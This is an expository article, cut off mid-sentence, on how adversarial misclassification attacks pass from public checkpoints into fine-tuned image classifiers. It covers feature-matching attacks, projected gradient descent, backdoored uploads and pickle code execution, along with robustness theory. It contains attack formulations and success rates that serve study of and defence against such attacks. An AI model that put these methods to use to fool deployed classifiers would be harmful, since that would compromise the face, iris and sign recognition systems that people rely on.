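# Transfer learning as a security risk: misclassification attacks on models fine-tuned from public checkpoints

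## How public models are reused, and what a misclassification attack is

Transfer learning means building a machine-learning model for a new task from a model already trained for another. A small hospital that wants a model to sort X-ray images rarely has enough labelled images to train one from scratch. It can instead download a public checkpoint, which contains a trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and retrain part or all of the model on its own images. The downloaded model is the source model and the result is a derived model; many papers call them "teacher" and "student". Because the checkpoint is public, someone who wants to fool the hospital's model can also download and study it.

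Developers reuse models in this way on a very large scale. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, and traced which ones developers had made from which. One IBM language model had 146 descendants, in a family tree five generations deep. Only five of its eighteen direct offspring were retrained models, though; the other thirteen were quantizations, which are copies of the same weights at lower numerical precision. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tracked 2.2 billion downloads from the same site between June 2020 and August 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automatic software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone runs. Classifiers make up only part of the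 traffic, but the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was a classifier that detects explicit images.

### Retraining a source model

A deep classifier consists of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the output of the layer before it. All the layers except the last make up the feature extractor, also called an encoder, which turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features E(x). Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, give the presence of certain objects in a picture, or of certain frequencies in a voice, as examples of what features can represent. The last layer then does some simple arithmetic:

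scores = W · E(x) + b

Here W has one row of weights per class, b has one constant per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

A builder who reuses a source model of N layers usually copies the first N − 1 and replaces the final layer with one that has as many outputs as the new task has classes. The builder then decides how much of the copied part to retrain. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) describe *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* as the first extensive study of how weaknesses pass between such models. They sorted the retraining options by K, the number of layers that the builder freezes, or leaves exactly as downloaded.

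With K = N − 1, the builder trains only the new final layer. This takes little data and computing, and it suits a task close to the one the source model already performs. With a smaller K, the builder keeps the lower layers, whose outputs represent basic features such as lines and edges, and retrains the upper ones. With K = 0, known as full fine-tuning, the builder retrains all the layers and uses the public weights only as a starting point.

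Wang and colleagues built classifiers for four tasks in all three ways. The source model for faces was trained on 2.6 million pictures of other people, and the source models for the other three tasks were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The table gives each derived model's accuracy on unattacked images.

| New task | Last layer only | Some layers frozen (best K) | Full fine-tuning |
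|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| 1,000 irises | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| 102 flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

The usual advice is to freeze more layers when the old and new tasks are similar. The face and flower results fit this advice, but the iris result fits it poorly. Close-ups of irises look little like ImageNet photographs, yet retraining only the last layer worked as well as any other approach. The amount of training data may matter as much as how similar the tasks are. When Wang and colleagues cut the face collection from 90 training images per person to 50, the classifier with only a new last layer still reached 97.69% accuracy, while unfreezing two more layers lowered accuracy to 19.1%.

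Transfer learning has an even larger advantage over training from scratch. In a separate trial, the same team used it to train the 65-person face classifier on ten images of each person, 650 in all, and the classifier reached 93.47% accuracy. A network of the same design that started from random weights and learned from the same 650 images did hardly better than guessing, which with 65 people is right about 1.5% of the time. The trial favoured transfer learning because the source model already recognised faces, but it shows why a builder with a small dataset has little choice but to reuse an existing model. Training from scratch can also take a lot of computation. InceptionV3, a widely reused image model of the period, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors.

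Parameter-efficient fine-tuning has spread since those experiments. The builder trains a small set of added or selected weights and leaves the rest alone. In LoRA, a well-known version, the builder adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, using thin matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. These additions can be made in many layers, so the features change even though the derived model still contains the public weights unaltered. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, those made with parameter-efficient methods accounted for 0.7% of downloads up to 2022 and 8.8% in 2025. Many such additions are artistic styles for image generators, so these figures are a poor guide to how common the methods are among classifiers.

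### Misclassification attacks

A misclassification attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier label it wrongly, typically while a person would still label it correctly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder but usually more useful to the attacker. For example, an untargeted attack may get a banned customer past a watch list, but entering a building as a particular employee requires a targeted one.

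An attacker who has never had access to the derived model may not know its labels, and so may be unable to name a target label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a target picture instead. The attack succeeds if the derived model gives the altered input the same label as the target picture, whatever that label is. A change to some third label counts as a failure.

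Without a limit on the change the exercise would be trivial, since the attacker could simply swap one photograph for another. The limit is the perturbation budget. If δ is the list of changes to the individual pixels, two measures are common:

- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. A budget of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Image studies often set ε at 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.
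- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²). It allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the picture stays nearly the same.

Both treat pixels as interchangeable, and human eyes do not work that way. Wang and colleagues therefore used DSSIM, short for structural dissimilarity, which tracks perceived change more closely. It starts from a similarity score, SSIM, that multiplies three comparisons between the original and altered images. With μ for average brightness, σ for its standard deviation and σ₁₂ for the covariance of the two images, and leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, these are:

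- luminance: 2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)
- contrast: 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)
- structure: σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂)

DSSIM is (1 − SSIM) / 2, so identical images score 0. The team used a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions. With DSSIM and L2 budgets set to give about the same attack success rate, the DSSIM images looked untouched, while the L2 images often had tattoo-like patterns on the faces. The researchers judged the images themselves, which is weaker evidence than a trial with independent viewers.

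The choice of measure affects how results compare, because a budget that is strict by one measure can be generous by another. For flowers, the team allowed a DSSIM of 0.003, which corresponded to an L2 of 13.52. For traffic signs, they allowed a DSSIM of 0.01, more than three times as much, but the L2 was only 7.77.

To find a good change within the budget, an attacker who has a model's weights uses the same calculus that trains models. Training computes how the error depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the error depends on each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to make the error larger. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, does this in many small steps. After each step it checks whether the image has left the budget and, if so, moves it back to the nearest permitted image. Under an L-infinity budget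 one step is

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇ loss))

where ∇ loss is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and "clip" returns each pixel to within ε of its original value. For a targeted attack the loss measures the distance from the chosen label, and the steps go downhill instead. An older shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model is right on 90% of ordinary images and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 80% of those, its robust accuracy is 18%. A targeted attack's success rate can't be converted to robust accuracy this way, because a failed targeted attack may still have produced some other wrong label. Robust accuracy is only as informative as the attack used to measure it, since a stronger attack may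 lower it. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones.

### What the attacker knows

The risk an attack poses depends on the knowledge and access the attacker needs. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Few operators publish the internals of a working system, so researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test the worst case.

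Query-based attacks use trial and error in place of the missing weights. If the system returns a confidence score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores shift when the input changes slightly. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is a modest number, though an operator who watches the traffic might notice them. In an ordinary transfer attack, the attacker can avoid queries altogether by training a substitute model for a similar task, computing the input change on the substitute, and trying it on the real target.

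An attacker with access to the public checkpoint behind a model falls somewhere in the range that NIST calls gray-box. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) defines this attacker's access exactly, in a study of models that interpret electroencephalograms, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker has every weight of the public feature extractor and can compute gradients through it, but has no access to the derived model's weights, outputs or training data, and may not query it while preparing the attack. The attacker also has a small set of labelled recordings for the same task, which might come from a public dataset. The study tests this attacker against derived models with only a new last layer and against fully fine-tuned ones.

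Other studies make different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and access. Lei and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't even know what the derived model is for. Wang and colleagues allowed roughly one query, the altered image itself, but assumed that the attacker knows which source model the builder used and which layers stayed frozen. They thought this realistic because services such as Google Cloud ML published those details in their tutorials. They argued that a proprietary source model wouldn't be safe either, since an attacker could pose as a customer to get it. A builder who departs from the tutorial without disclosing it makes the attack harder, although there are few good public models to guess from.

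The operator of a derived model can sensibly cap queries to guard against trial and error, but a cap does nothing against an attacker who does all the computing on a private copy of the source model. Keeping the derived weights secret helps only to the extent that retraining has made them different from the public ones. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, a 2026 defence paper, describes a defender who has no control over how the source model was produced and no knowledge of its training data, but has full access to the checkpoint and complete control over the retraining.

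### Accidents, tampering and malicious code

The attacks described so far exploit accidental weaknesses. An honest publisher releases a model, and an attacker searches for small changes to its inputs that cause it to misclassify them. NIST notes that adversarial examples are widespread across model designs and applications.

An attacker can also tamper with the weights before the builder downloads them. Rezaei and Liu describe an attacker who plants a backdoor in a known source model and uploads the result as a valid version. The backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. On normal inputs the tampered model behaves much like the original, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Unlike the other attacker, this one must get people to adopt the tampered file.

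Attackers may have aims other than causing a wrong label. In *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) list attacks that try to learn whether a given record was in the training data or to copy a model's hidden weights, and they add their own method for reconstructing a model's inputs from its outputs. These attacks breach privacy or steal the model, while the classifier continues to give correct labels.

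Malicious code in the model file is a separate risk. Some checkpoint file formats can carry instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, the Python module that the PyTorch framework relies on to load models, can run arbitrary code when it opens a file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a model that still appeared in 594 references across 449 code repositories despite carrying a warning about this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites an earlier survey of Hugging Face that found multiple infected models. Such code can attack the builder's computer as soon as the file loads, whatever the classifier is for. The remedies are ordinary software security measures, namely scanners and file formats that store only numbers. They don't protect against accidental or planted weaknesses in the weights, because a file that contains only numbers can have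 either.

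## Theory: why copied layers carry their weaknesses into a new model

If two pictures produce exactly the same numbers at some layer of a classifier, every later layer also computes the same results for both, because each layer uses only the previous layer's output, and so the classifier gives both pictures the same label. Wang and colleagues used this fact to design their attack.

Suppose a builder freezes the first K layers of a source model and trains the rest. Write F(x) for the output of layer K and h for everything the builder trained after it, so that the derived model computes h(F(x)). The attacker can't see h, but F is in the public checkpoint. The attacker picks a target picture t and looks for an altered picture x′ with F(x′) = F(t). If the search succeeds, then

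h(F(x′)) = h(F(t))

for any h at all. It makes no difference how many layers the builder added, what data they learned from or what the new classes are. Whatever label the derived model gives the target picture, right or wrong, it also gives x′. The same altered picture would work in this way against every derived model that keeps those K layers.

Some networks, such as ResNet50 and InceptionV3, have connections that skip layers, so a layer can receive input from further back than the previous layer. Wang and colleagues point out that the argument still applies to whole blocks of layers, because each block takes its input only from the block before.

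Exact equality is hard to reach, though. A feature extractor usually outputs far fewer numbers than it takes in, so many inputs must share the same features, but the perturbation budget around the attacker's picture may not contain one that matches the target. The argument also weakens as K shrinks. With full fine-tuning, K is 0, so the two models share only the input picture, and nothing but the target picture itself is an exact match. These cases need an argument that tolerates some error.

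### When the match is only approximate

If the builder trained only a new last layer, it is possible to work out how close a match has to be. Let y be the class that the derived model gives the target picture, and j any rival class. The margin of y over j is the score of y minus the score of j. Moving the features by a distance d can reduce this margin by at most d times ‖W_y − W_j‖, the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. So y stays ahead of j as long as d is smaller than the margin divided by that length. Taking the smallest such value over all the rivals gives

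r = min over j ≠ y of (score_y(t) − score_j(t)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

Any input whose features lie less than r from the target's features gets the target's label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same formula for the distance from an input to the nearest class boundary of a linear classifier. The last layer of a derived model is also a linear classifier, but its inputs are features instead of pixels.

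This small example uses two features and no constants b. The target picture has features (3, 1) and the attacked picture has features (2.5, 1.8), so the distance between them is d = √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94. Three builders have each put their own two-class last layer on the same frozen extractor. For the builder whose weight difference is (2, −2), the margin at the target is 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4 and the length of the weight difference is √8 = 2.83, so r = 4 / 2.83 = 1.41.

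| Weight difference | Margin at the target | r | Margin at the attacked picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 3.00 | 5.0 | Attack works |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 1.41 | 1.4 | Attack works |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0.45 | −1.1 | Attack fails |

The attacker can compute d from the public checkpoint without knowing any of the three last layers. One altered picture fools two of them but fails against the third, because the target picture is itself close to that classifier's boundary. An attacker therefore has a better chance with a target picture that is typical of its class, since a derived model is more likely to classify it with a wide margin.

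An attack is guaranteed to succeed at a distance below r, but it can also succeed at a larger one. An attacked picture with features (3.5, 0.2) is also 0.94 from the target, on the other side, and the third classifier gives it a margin of 3.1 in favour of the target class. Direction matters as well as distance, and the attacker can't see which directions are safe. Non-zero constants b would change the margins, and therefore r, but not the formula. Doubling all the weights and constants would leave r unchanged, because both the margin and the length would double.

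### What retraining changes

When the builder also retrains the feature extractor, the features that the attacker computes on the public copy are no longer quite the features that the derived model computes. Suppose retraining moves the attacked picture's features by at most e. They then lie at most d + e from the point the attacker aimed at, which is (3, 1) in the example. The attack still works if

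d + e < r

where r is now the distance from that point to the nearest boundary of the builder's new last layer. The first classifier in the table tolerates an e of up to 2.06 and the second an e of up to 0.47. Retraining will usually move the target picture's features as well. That does not upset the calculation as long as the new last layer still assigns the point (3, 1) to the target class.

This predicts that attacks weaken as retraining gets heavier. An attacker with more computing power may be able to reduce d, but can't control e or measure it without the derived weights. Once e exceeds r − d, success is no longer guaranteed. The attack may still work, because the features may have moved parallel to the boundary or away from it, so the theory predicts a trend but not the point at which attacks stop working.

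The number of weights that the builder retrained also doesn't determine e. Full fine-tuning in very small steps may barely change the features. LoRA trains few parameters, but their effects can add up across layers.

### Where the weaknesses come from

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known explanation of why a change too small for a person to notice can move a picture's features so far. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that ordinary training data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

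Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature here is any function f that turns an input into a number, with its outputs scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above some positive number γ even after an attacker has changed every input, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible.
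- It is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on ordinary inputs and the attacker can push the average below zero.

Standard training rewards a model for usefulness and nothing else, so the model learns both kinds.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy model in which a classifier is both very accurate and very fragile. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak ones. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time.

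An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06, against the label moves their mean from η to −η, and a classifier that uses the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind, any classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. Any standard classifier trained on such data would use the same weak features, so an attack made for one would work on the others.

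Photographs don't necessarily have this structure. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because near-identical pictures with different labels are too rare to show up in the usual test sets. If they are right, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, even if standard training doesn't find one.

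Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in real pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model put it in another class, chosen at random. They relabelled each picture with that class and trained a new model on the results. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but the new model scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, where guessing would score 10%. In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of a training picture always pointed to the wrong class. The model still scored 43.7%. It could have learned the right answers only from the tiny alterations, so the results are strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that models use them.

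Another of their experiments comes close to the attack on transfer learning. They altered a picture until its features just before the final layer resembled those of an unrelated picture. With an ordinary model, the result still tended to look like the original despite having the other picture's features, which is what an attacker needs. They set no perturbation budget, though, so the experiment does not show how often a match is possible within one.

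The explanation is incomplete, including on the role of copied weights. Ilyas and colleagues used non-robust features to explain why an attack on one model often works on another trained independently. They argued that models trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. By that account, a derived model would share weaknesses with its source even if the builder had copied no weights, provided the training data were similar enough.

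Copying the weights adds a second route for weaknesses to reach the new model. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that use non-robust features from those that exploit irregularities in one particular set of weights, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell the two apart, they trained four more versions of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much an altered image changed their combined output. If the output hardly changed, the weakness was specific to the original weights. A sizable share of the successful attacks were bugs at small budgets, but most used non-robust features at larger ones.

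An attacker using an independently trained substitute can't count on bugs, because the real target won't have the same ones. With the public checkpoint, an attacker can use bugs in layers that the builder froze, since the derived model contains the same weights. Crawford and colleagues did not test derived models, so this is an inference from the equality argument, which holds whatever the reason for two pictures having equal features. Bugs may be less useful in practice than this suggests. When the team altered pictures in a way designed not to fool the extra copies, and then applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the attacked model returned to the true label about 86% of the time. Ordinary attacks still worked in 95% of cases after the same changes.

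A model's weaknesses also seem to depend on how it was trained. Many source models are self-supervised, which means they learn from unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extracted non-robust features from models trained with labels and tried to train models on them by four methods, three of them self-supervised. With these features, the worst-performing method on CIFAR-10 reached only 31% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary pictures, against 79% with robust features. Attacks computed on one type of model also rarely worked on another. Non-robust features therefore depend partly on the training method, not only on the data. Even so, a new model that copies layers from a self-supervised extractor inherits whatever weaknesses that extractor has.

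Ilyas and colleagues also reported that a model trained on pictures stripped of non-robust features became robust without adversarial training, but this result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the stripped pictures still contained non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features may respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, which could make them hard to separate from robust features. If so, a derived model that relies on the meaningful patterns would tend to keep the non-robust features too.

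### What the features can guarantee

The distance r can also help the builder. Measured from an ordinary input, it is how far the input's features can move before the label might change. If no alteration within the budget moves them that far, no attack within the budget can succeed. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this, along with a bound on how much an attack can raise a classifier's average loss, or error:

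attacked loss − ordinary loss ≤ L(W) · C₁ · A + C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

A is the adversarial sensitivity score, which is the largest shift in features that the budget allows for each input, averaged over n sample inputs. L(W) measures the size of the last layer's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, it is the length of the longest row of W. The last term allows for sampling error, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ρ.

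The proof assumes that the last layer is linear. It also assumes that the loss stays between 0 and C₂ and changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores (C₁ = 2 for cross-entropy). The sample inputs must be independent draws from the data the classifier will face. They shouldn't be its training examples, because the proof treats the classifier as fixed before the inputs are drawn. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the source model.

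A builder can compute the score A from unlabelled pictures before training anything. A low score guarantees that a new linear layer with modest weights will lose little under attack. If the score is high, the layer may or may not be vulnerable, because the features may move in directions that it ignores. The bound therefore supports the claim that a robust extractor passes on its robustness, but it does not prove that a fragile extractor makes every classifier built on it fragile. Evidence for that has to come from experiments with attacks.

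Nern and colleagues tested the bound by putting new last layers on two adversarially trained source models. One was trained on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. With CIFAR-10 as the new task, A was 0.98 and L(W) was 4.4, so the bound allowed the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, apart from sampling error. The loss rose by only 0.74. The test based on r was also conservative. The classifier withstood attack on 42.2% of the test pictures, but only 13.4% met the condition that guarantees this. Every picture that met the condition kept its label. However, the researchers estimated the largest feature shift by running an attack, which can miss the true maximum, so robustness is not strictly guaranteed even for the 13.4%.

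The score worked better as a warning sign. On the second source model, trained on ImageNet, scenes such as forests and streets gave a score of 2.75, and an attack lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 85.3%. Greyscale pictures of clothing gave a score of 53.2, and an attack lowered accuracy from 87% to zero.

The bound also suggests keeping the last layer's weights small. When the team penalised large weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier, L(W) fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller rise in loss does not necessarily mean fewer wrong labels. Halving all the weights and constants would also halve L(W) without changing r or any label.

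Nern and colleagues found that a source model's original score no longer predicted robustness after full fine-tuning. This fits the argument about e, since full fine-tuning changes the features that the score describes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier built on the CIFAR-100 model, it raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93.

### A toy model of fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, extended the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues to argue that retraining more of a model makes it rely on weaker features. In their version the source model gives each of the d weak features a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They then ask how large η must be for the tuned classifier to reach 99% accuracy. Their answer is

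η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99%. Full fine-tuning means k = d, which lowers the requirement from 2.33/√d to 2.33/√(2d), a drop of 29%. From this they conclude that full fine-tuning lets a model reach high accuracy with features that are individually weaker, and that this makes it more vulnerable.

The derivation contains a mistake. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight. This doubles the weighted sum without changing its sign, so the classifier's labels and the required η must stay the same.

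The error is in the variance. Li and colleagues write the weighted sum as d terms plus k further terms and add up the variances as if all k + d were independent, which gives (k + d)/d². But the k further terms repeat features that are already in the sum. A feature that counts twice contributes four times its variance, not two. With k features at weight 2/d and d − k at weight 1/d, the variance is

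(4k + d − k) / d² = (d + 3k) / d²

and the requirement becomes

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

This equals 2.33/√d at k = 0 and k = d. It is larger in between, peaking at 6% higher when k is a third of d, so fine-tuning in this toy model never lowers the required strength of the features. With d = 10,000, the original formula gives η = 0.0165 as enough for 99% accuracy after full fine-tuning, but the true accuracy at that value is 95%.

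Even a correct bound of this kind would give little information about what a model learns, because the strength η describes the data, which fine-tuning doesn't change, and the derivation fixes the weights by hand. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η reverses the average of the weighted sum for every value of k, so the toy model gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more fragile than lighter methods. Li and colleagues describe the derivation as preliminary, and their measurements on 231 fine-tuned models do not depend on it.

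## Attack experiments on models that keep the public layers frozen

The equality argument helps an attacker only if they can bring one picture's features close to another's without visibly changing the first picture. Wang and colleagues tested whether this is possible on their classifiers for faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. For each task, they attacked the most accurate version.

### Matching a target picture

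As in the equality argument, F(x) is the output of layer K and t is the target picture. Starting from a picture s of another class, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that solves

minimise ‖F(x′) − F(t)‖ subject to DSSIM(x′, s) < P

where the distance between the features is L2 and P is the perturbation budget. To search with an ordinary optimiser, the team replaced the limit with a penalty:

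minimise ‖F(x′) − F(t)‖ + λ · max(DSSIM(x′, s) − P, 0)²

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows outside it, so with a large λ the search gains almost nothing by exceeding the budget. Each search ran for 2,000 steps and took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, but the search still needs a target image. The team gave it five and kept the result whose features came closest to those of a target.

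For each task, the researchers randomly drew 1,000 pairs of starting and target pictures, using only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and had not seen in training. Random pairing made the test harder because the attack often had to give a male actor the features of an actress, or match faces with different lighting and skin tones. A real attacker could choose a starting picture that already resembles the target.

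| Task | Layers retrained | DSSIM budget | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last layer only | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last layer only | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 16 | 0.01 or 0.005 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The paper gives two different perturbation budgets for traffic signs, 0.01 in one section and 0.005 in the next, but reports the same success rates for both. The sample images in its appendix are labeled 0.01, which is probably the correct value.

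*Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, an earlier poster on the face attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reports that the attack's changes were mostly in the hair and around the edges of the face, where they are hard to see. It also reports that a face classifier of the same design reached 42.31% accuracy when trained from random weights. Training only a new last layer had given far higher accuracy than training from random weights or full fine-tuning, so the most accurate way to build the face classifier was also one of the easiest to attack.

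In the table, attacks succeed less often as the builder retrains more layers, as the theory predicts. But the tasks also differ in their source models, numbers of classes and budgets, any of which could affect the success rate. The table alone therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from retraining.

### Choosing the layer to match

The team got clearer evidence by attacking each classifier at successive layers. Targeted attacks on the face classifier succeeded more than 88% of the time when they matched features at layer 13 or above, but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10 or below. On the iris classifier, success fell from about 96% to less than 40%.

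Since the public layers were frozen, exactly matching the target image's output at any of them would have fooled the classifier. The lower layers are harder to match because their outputs represent lines and edges. An attacker would nearly have to redraw the target image to copy those, and the limit on image changes rules that out.

On traffic signs, the attack's success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer. At earlier layers, the attack ran into the same difficulty with lines and edges. The builder had retrained the later layers, so an attacker who targeted them was matching features that the derived model no longer computed. Because the classifier and the budget stayed the same throughout, these results are better evidence than the table provides that the frozen layers are what make a derived model vulnerable.

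The peak also helps an attacker who doesn't know which layers the builder froze. The attacker can start at the deepest layer and work down, trying a few altered pictures at each layer to find where the success rate is highest. This takes far fewer queries than searching by trial and error for every picture.

Untargeted attacks on the iris classifier worked almost every time at every layer, including those where most targeted attacks failed. Wang and colleagues traced this to the classifier's sensitivity to any noise. Removing a random 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88% to 52%. The 100% untargeted success rate is therefore weak evidence of a weakness inherited from the public model. The targeted success rate is much stronger evidence, because random noise would rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000.

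### Attacks on the source model's own labels

A simpler attack is to alter a picture so that the source model misclassifies it and hope that the derived model does too. Wang and colleagues tried this with a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner. The two models have different labels, so only an untargeted test made sense. In all four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled the derived model.

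They explain that the attack looks for a decision boundary between two of the source model's classes, but the builder has discarded the layer that draws those boundaries. An image just across the boundary between two ImageNet dog breeds need not be near any boundary between traffic signs. The derived model inherits only the features, so an attacker has to target those.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. The Carlini and Wagner method searches for the smallest change that fools the model it attacks, so it may have altered the images much less than the feature-matching budget allowed. Wang and colleagues do not report how large the changes were. A larger change aimed at the source model's labels might have moved the features further and fooled more derived models.

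*Headless Horseman* (2020) suggests that an attacker who knows the feature extractor can fool a derived model without access to its last layer, or "head". Abdelkader and colleagues froze an ImageNet model, trained a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, and assumed that the attacker knew neither the new classes nor how many there were. The attacker ran projected gradient descent on the original ImageNet classifier, pushing each picture towards a label that the classifier had ranked below its first choice. The ImageNet labels did not have to describe the picture correctly, because they only gave the attack a direction.

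The attack raised the derived model's error from 22.1% to 66.2%, using an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels and 80 steps of descent. The abstract describes this as lowering a ResNet18's accuracy by over 40% (meaning percentage points). The paper is inconsistent about the network. Its description of the experiment names ResNet50 as the model under attack, then refers to "the same" ResNet18 extractor.

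More importantly, random noise of the same magnitude raised the error to 44.4% without any attack. Noise therefore accounts for about half of the 44-point rise, and the attacker's knowledge of the source model added about 22 points. The attack still raised the error more than noise did at every number of steps the team tried.

Both results can be right. Pushing a picture well into another ImageNet class changes its features a lot, which will often change the output of a derived model that shares those features, while pushing it just over the boundary changes them very little. The attack also worked better when it aimed at labels the ImageNet classifier already rated as likely. Abdelkader and colleagues took this as a sign that the features easiest to disturb in one model are also the easiest to disturb in the other.

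They also tested whether an attacker needs a last layer by replacing it with the distance from a picture's features to the average features of each class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for an attack that used the last layer. With half that budget, the accuracies were 37.6% and 35.2%, respectively. The experiment supports the idea that features are enough for an attack, but it does not measure the danger of copying layers, because the attacker's network and the attacked one were trained separately and shared no weights.

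### Attacks without a picture of the target

Feature matching requires a picture that the derived model assigns to the desired class. Someone trying to get past a face or fingerprint check may not have one. Rezaei and Liu (2019) designed an attack for this case in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. The attacker tries to drive a single feature to an extreme value and keep all the others at zero or below.

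It exploits the way classifiers usually report confidence. A function called softmax turns the scores of the last layer into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class j = exp(score_j) / (exp(score_1) + exp(score_2) + …)

Suppose that one feature has a weight of 0.02 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, and that every other feature is zero. If the feature has an ordinary value of 24, their scores are 0.48 and 0.24, and the classifier gives Alice a probability of 56%. If the feature is 1,000, the scores are 20 and 10, and Alice's probability is above 99.99%. The attacker can't see the weights, but one person almost certainly has the largest weight for that feature, and an extreme value pushes that person's probability close to 100% even if the difference in weights is small.

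To push feature i towards 1,000, the attacker changes the picture to minimise

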